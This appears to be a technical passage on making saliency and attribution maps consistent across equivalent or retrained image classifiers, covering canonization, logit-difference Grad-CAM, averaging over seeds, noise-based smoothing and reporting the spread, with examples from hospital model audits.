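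Canonization rewrites a network into a standard form before LRP or a similar method runs. If two networks differ only in how they arrange certain layers, both end up in the same form and get the same map. In practice, canonization mostly means folding batch normalisation into a neighbouring convolution.

Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, show how to fold normalisation layers into convolutions in several architectures. In VGG and ResNet, the normalisation directly follows a convolution and folds into it. In DenseNet, a ReLU separates the normalisation from the next convolution, so the normalisation and the ReLU have to swap places first. For example, if the normalisation computes $2x-6$ and a ReLU follows, the result is zero whenever $x$ is below 3. Replacing $x$ with $\max(x,3)$ and then computing $2x-6$ gives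 the same output. The normalisation is now next to the convolution and can be folded into it.

Folding forwards like this can give wrong values at the edges of the image, where convolutions add a border of zeros. Suppose the normalisation adds 2 to every cell, and the next convolution sums three neighbouring cells. The bias has to rise by 6 in the middle of a row but only by 4 at the end, where one of the three cells is a padded zero. An ordinary convolution uses the same bias everywhere, so it can't be correct in both places, and the tester should check that the logits still match.

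*Measurably Stronger Explanation Reliability via Model Canonization* (2022) gave the first quantitative evidence that canonization improves LRP-type maps, using VGG-16 and ResNet-18. Pahde and colleagues then tested canonization with three LRP-type methods on four ImageNet classifiers. On DenseNet-121, faithfulness (how fast the class score falls when the highest-ranked regions are blurred) rose from 0.15–0.26 to 0.31–0.33. It didn't change on ResNet-18, and on EfficientNet-B0 it fell from 0.29 to 0.20 for one LRP variant.

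These scores assess one network at a time. Equivalent networks get equal maps only if canonization brings them to the same form, which it wouldn't for the small networks $f$ and $g$ because they have no normalisation layers. There is also more than one standard form, so a report should name the form as well as the LRP rule. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* mentions replacing batch normalisation with a 1 by 1 convolution as an alternative to merging it.

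Saliency maps and integrated gradients don't need canonization. For Grad-CAM, it is enough to compute both networks' heatmaps from the feature maps after normalisation and ReLU, and to scale the heatmaps the same way. This takes no extra work, but it can't correct for feature maps that have shifted sideways in one network.

### Explaining differences between logits

A term added to every logit changes a logit's gradient but not the probabilities. Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, avoid this by replacing the logit in the Grad-CAM formula with a difference,

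$$\Delta^c=y^c-\beta,$$

where $\beta$ summarises the logits of the other classes, so that a common term cancels. They compare three choices of $\beta$.

| $\beta$ | Formula for $C$ classes | What the map explains |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{j\ne c}y^j$ | The class against a typical rival |
| Maximum | $\max_{j\ne c}y^j$ | The class against its strongest rival |
| Log-sum-exp | $\log\big(\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{j\ne c}e^{y^j}\big)$ | The class against all rivals, weighted by their probabilities |

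With the mean, $\Delta^c$ is $C/(C-1)$ times the logit minus the average of all logits, the target recommended earlier for saliency maps, so the two targets give the same maps after scaling. With log-sum-exp, $\Delta^c$ equals $\log\frac{P_c}{1-P_c}$ plus a constant. Its gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of the probability but doesn't shrink as the network becomes certain.

The maximum is a poor choice when the top rival classes have nearly equal logits. If "dog" has a logit of 3.01 and "fox" has 3.00, a tiny change in weights can make "fox" the strongest rival, and the map for "cat" then shows a contrast with "fox" instead of "dog".

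The mean version produced almost the same maps as standard Grad-CAM on 5,000 ImageNet photographs and four ordinary networks, with a mean squared difference below 0.001 on maps scaled from 0 to 1. It can therefore replace Grad-CAM without making older heatmaps obsolete. But the similarity also suggests that the common term is small in ordinary networks, so removing it should have little effect for most near pairs.

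The mean version helps more when someone has tampered with the network. Piland and colleagues fine-tuned each network for one epoch to move its heatmaps to the edges of the image while preserving its predictions. On ResNet-50, the mean squared difference between the old and new maps was 0.232 for Grad-CAM and 0.057 for the mean version. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, the mean version gave no protection (0.111 against 0.115). An attacker who knew about the mean version could also train against it.

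### Averaging over retrained networks

For networks that differ only in the randomness of training, Woerl and colleagues recommend averaging the maps. If the deviations of the individual maps are unrelated, averaging $n$ of them raises the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of $\sqrt n$, which is about 5.5 for 30 networks and 7 for 50. The conversion from ratios to cosine similarity also gives the number of networks needed. For two separate averages to reach a similarity of $s$, each needs about

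$$n=\frac{s}{(1-s)\,r^2}$$

networks, where $r$ is the ratio for a single network. The estimates below apply this formula to their results for ResNet18 on Imagenette.

| Method | Ratio, one network | Ratio, average of 30 | Networks per average for a similarity of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.695 | 3.8 | 19 |
| Input gradients | 0.589 | 3.2 | 26 |
| SHAP | 0.386 | 2.1 | 61 |

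The tester should average the signed gradients across networks before taking absolute values, so that noise can cancel. If two networks have gradients of 3 and −3 at a pixel, their average is 0, but the average of their absolute values is 3. For the same reason, the tester should average Grad-CAM maps before applying the final ReLU.

Black and colleagues also found that maps of ensembles agree with each other more than maps of single networks do. The similarity rose linearly with the number of networks in the ensemble, up to 20, the most they tested. It can't keep rising linearly, because similarity can't exceed 1.

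Training dozens of networks is expensive, so *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* looks for ways to get more out of a few. One is to connect two trained networks, with weights $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$, by a curve along which the loss stays low:

$$\phi(t)=(1-t)^2\omega_1+2t(1-t)\theta+t^2\omega_2,\qquad 0\le t\le 1.$$

Finding the bend $\theta$ takes some extra training, but every value of $t$ then gives another usable network. Combining such curves with weight noise improved agreement up to five times as much as simply averaging the same number of trained networks. The experiments used tabular financial data, so the gain for images is unknown.

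Averaging over seeds doesn't remove the influence of the architecture or the training settings, which all the networks share. There is also no easy way to prevent the noise. When Woerl and colleagues replaced batch normalisation with instance normalisation, which standardises each image separately, the ratio for input gradients rose only from 0.694 to 0.702.

### Adding noise to the weights or the image

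If only one trained network is available, the tester can average the explanations from noisy copies of it. NoiseGrad, a method by Bykov and colleagues, creates these copies by multiplying the weights by random noise.

Averaging gradients over copies of a model with noisy weights can make them more stable but less accurate. For example, in the one-pixel model $\mathrm{ReLU}(wx-1)$ at $x=1$, moving $w$ from 0.999 to 1.001 makes the gradient jump from 0 to 1.001. With 5% noise on the weight, the average gradient over many copies only moves from 0.51 to 0.53. But an average near 0.5 describes neither model well, since the true gradient is 0 for the first and about 1 for the second.

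Bykov and colleagues tested NoiseGrad on a ResNet-9 trained on handwritten digits pasted onto photographs. When the image changed slightly, the largest change in the map was 0.076 for plain gradients, 0.059 for SmoothGrad, 0.022 for NoiseGrad and 0.015 for the two combined. This test measured stability within one network. The evidence that weight noise makes different networks' explanations more alike comes from the financial data.

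Ten noisy copies of the network are usually enough for NoiseGrad, and the maps stopped changing visibly at 25 copies. Combining NoiseGrad with SmoothGrad multiplies the number of gradient computations, so ten noisy networks and ten noisy images require 100 per map.

In *On the Trade-Off between Stability and Fidelity of Gaussian-Smoothed Saliency Maps*, Ye and Farnia (2024) directly tested how well saliency maps agree between networks when they are smoothed by adding noise to the image. They trained two ResNet50 networks on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet photographs and compared the networks' maps with and without smoothing. Each smoothed map was the average of maps from 100 noisy copies of the image, and the noise had a standard deviation of 15% of the pixel range.

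| Method | SSIM, plain | SSIM, smoothed | IoU of top 500 pixels, plain | IoU of top 500 pixels, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | 0.163 | 0.227 | 0.061 | 0.122 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.270 | 0.326 | 0.085 | 0.163 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.872 | 0.846 | 0.110 | 0.158 |

Smoothing doubles the overlap for input gradients, but the two networks still share only about 109 of their top 500 pixels (an IoU of 0.122), up from about 57. Grad-CAM's SSIM falls slightly because smoothing sometimes changes one network's heatmap a lot and the other's very little.

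Woerl and colleagues got mixed results when they applied SmoothGrad to integrated gradients. For ResNet101, the signal-to-noise ratio rose from 0.744 to 0.878 on CIFAR-10 but fell from 0.577 to 0.470 on Imagenette.

More noise makes the maps more stable but moves them further from the originals. Ye and Farnia prove that the distance between the smoothed and plain maps has an upper bound proportional to $\sigma$, and the distance itself also grew with $\sigma$ in their experiments. They call this a loss of fidelity, though SmoothGrad correctly describes a blurred version of the model, which could be more useful than the exact gradient for studying larger changes to the image. However, Bykov and colleagues found that the usual noise levels of 10% to 20% significantly reduce accuracy, so part of a SmoothGrad map comes from noisy images that the network misclassifies.

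### Training smoother networks

Developers can also train a network whose gradients vary less. The mildest option is to train on noisy images. *SmoothGrad* (2017) found that this smooths the maps further. Wider networks also have more similar gradients across random seeds.

Bhusal and colleagues go further and combine adversarial training with a smoothing block inside the network. The block blurs each feature map $A$ with a Gaussian filter $G_\sigma$, mixes the channels with a 1 by 1 convolution and adds the result to the original:

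$$A+\mathrm{Conv}_{1\times1}\big(G_\sigma(A)\big).$$

They place it after the first convolutional or residual block. It is meant to correct the side effect of adversarial training mentioned earlier, a higher (worse) Relative Output Stability score.

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative Output Stability, Fashion-MNIST | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
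| Relative Output Stability, CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Relative Output Stability, Imagenette | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| Accuracy, Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy, Imagenette | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |

The block undoes some of the damage, but ordinarily trained networks still score best on all three datasets. The smoothed networks do better when stability is measured by how similar the maps are for clean and noisy images. Bhusal and colleagues didn't compare separately trained networks, so their results don't show that smoother training makes retrained models produce similar maps.

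The loss of accuracy would rule out smoothed networks for most hospitals, and people looking at the saliency maps might not notice it. In one study, 65 graduate students looked at saliency maps for images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and rated their trust in the classification from 1 to 5. Their ratings averaged 2.02 for ordinary networks and 3.14 for smoothed ones, although the smoothed networks are about ten points less accurate on these datasets.

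Developers could also train the new model to reproduce the old model's maps, an approach related to Park and colleagues' attribution-preserving compression. But matching maps would then be much weaker evidence that the two models use the same regions, because training rewarded the match.

### What an average describes

The main objection to averaging over networks is that nobody may be using the model that the average describes. For gradients, this model is easy to identify, because

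$$\frac1n\sum_{m=1}^n\nabla F_m(x)=\nabla\Big(\frac1n\sum_{m=1}^nF_m(x)\Big).$$

The average map is exactly the map of an ensemble that averages the networks' outputs. If the hospital deploys that ensemble, the objection no longer applies, but every diagnosis takes $n$ times as much computation.

If the hospital deploys only one of the networks, the average of their maps can be badly wrong about that network. Suppose the hospital trains three pneumonia classifiers. Two rely on the lungs, and their maps score the lungs 1 and a metal marker in the corner 0. The third has the opposite scores. The averaged map scores the lungs 0.67 and the marker 0.33. If the hospital deploys the third classifier, a doctor reading this map would conclude that the classifier relies mainly on the lungs, when it ignores them.

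*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) explains why this conflict is hard to avoid when features are correlated, as neighbouring pixels usually are. If two features carry the same information, a model can rely on either one, and which one it uses may depend on the random seed. The paper proves that no ranking of such features can be faithful to the model, stable across retrained models and complete (ranking every feature above or below every other) at once. Averaging over many models gives the two features about the same score, which makes the ranking stable but hides which feature a particular model uses.

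For someone studying the disease, the tie is the right answer, because both features predict it equally well. Woerl and colleagues recommend averaging for this kind of research, where the classifier is only a tool for learning about the data. For someone auditing a deployed classifier, the tie hides how much that classifier relies on each feature. Ye and Farnia similarly say of smoothing that stability matters more for making discoveries about the data, while fidelity matters more for explaining a model's mistakes.

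### Showing the spread

The tester can show where the networks disagree by adding a second map of the standard deviation at each pixel. In Woerl and colleagues' experiment, both the mean and the standard deviation stabilized after a fairly small number of networks. In the example with three classifiers, the standard deviation is 0.47 for both the lungs and the marker. That is large compared with the means of 0.67 and 0.33, so the reader can see that individual classifiers differ.

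The hospital shouldn't divide the standard deviation by $\sqrt n$ for this purpose. That would give the uncertainty of the mean, which shrinks as the hospital trains more networks, even if the networks differ just as much.

An audit should show the deployed classifier's map as the main picture, with the spread across training runs beside it. Where the spread is large, another run might have produced a different map, so the deployed classifier's map is weak evidence about the disease.

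### Choosing a remedy

| Purpose | Remedy | Cost or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Compare a network with an exact rewrite of it | Same standard form for LRP, same reading point and scaling for Grad-CAM | Logits must match |
| Remove terms common to all logits | Logit minus the mean of the other logits | Almost none |
| Audit a deployed classifier | Its own unsmoothed map, checked by covering regions | Extra runs of the model |
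| Check whether an update changed the evidence | Unsmoothed maps of both versions, checked by covering regions | Smoothing could hide the change |
| Learn which features predict an outcome | Average over about 30 retrained networks, with the spread | 30 training runs |
| Get a less noisy map from one network | Noise on the image or the weights | 10 to 100 gradient computations and some loss of fidelity |

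The tester has to repeat the randomisation test with the same settings after any smoothing or averaging, because a procedure that makes maps more alike may also make them depend less on the model. Ye and Farnia leave open how the noise level affects this test. Bykov and colleagues found that maps from trained and randomised networks were slightly more correlated when made with NoiseGrad than with SmoothGrad.

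The new floor also shows whether smoothing has helped. Suppose smoothing raises the similarity within a near pair from 0.30 to 0.50, but also raises the floor, the similarity between trained and randomised networks, from 0.05 to 0.35. The near pair's similarity was 26% of the way from the floor to a perfect score before smoothing and is 23% of the way afterwards, so the higher similarity isn't an improvement.

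If a method averages explanations over retrained networks, the tester should randomise every network. Randomising only the deployed classifier would not change the average of the others, which is another reason not to use that average in an audit.
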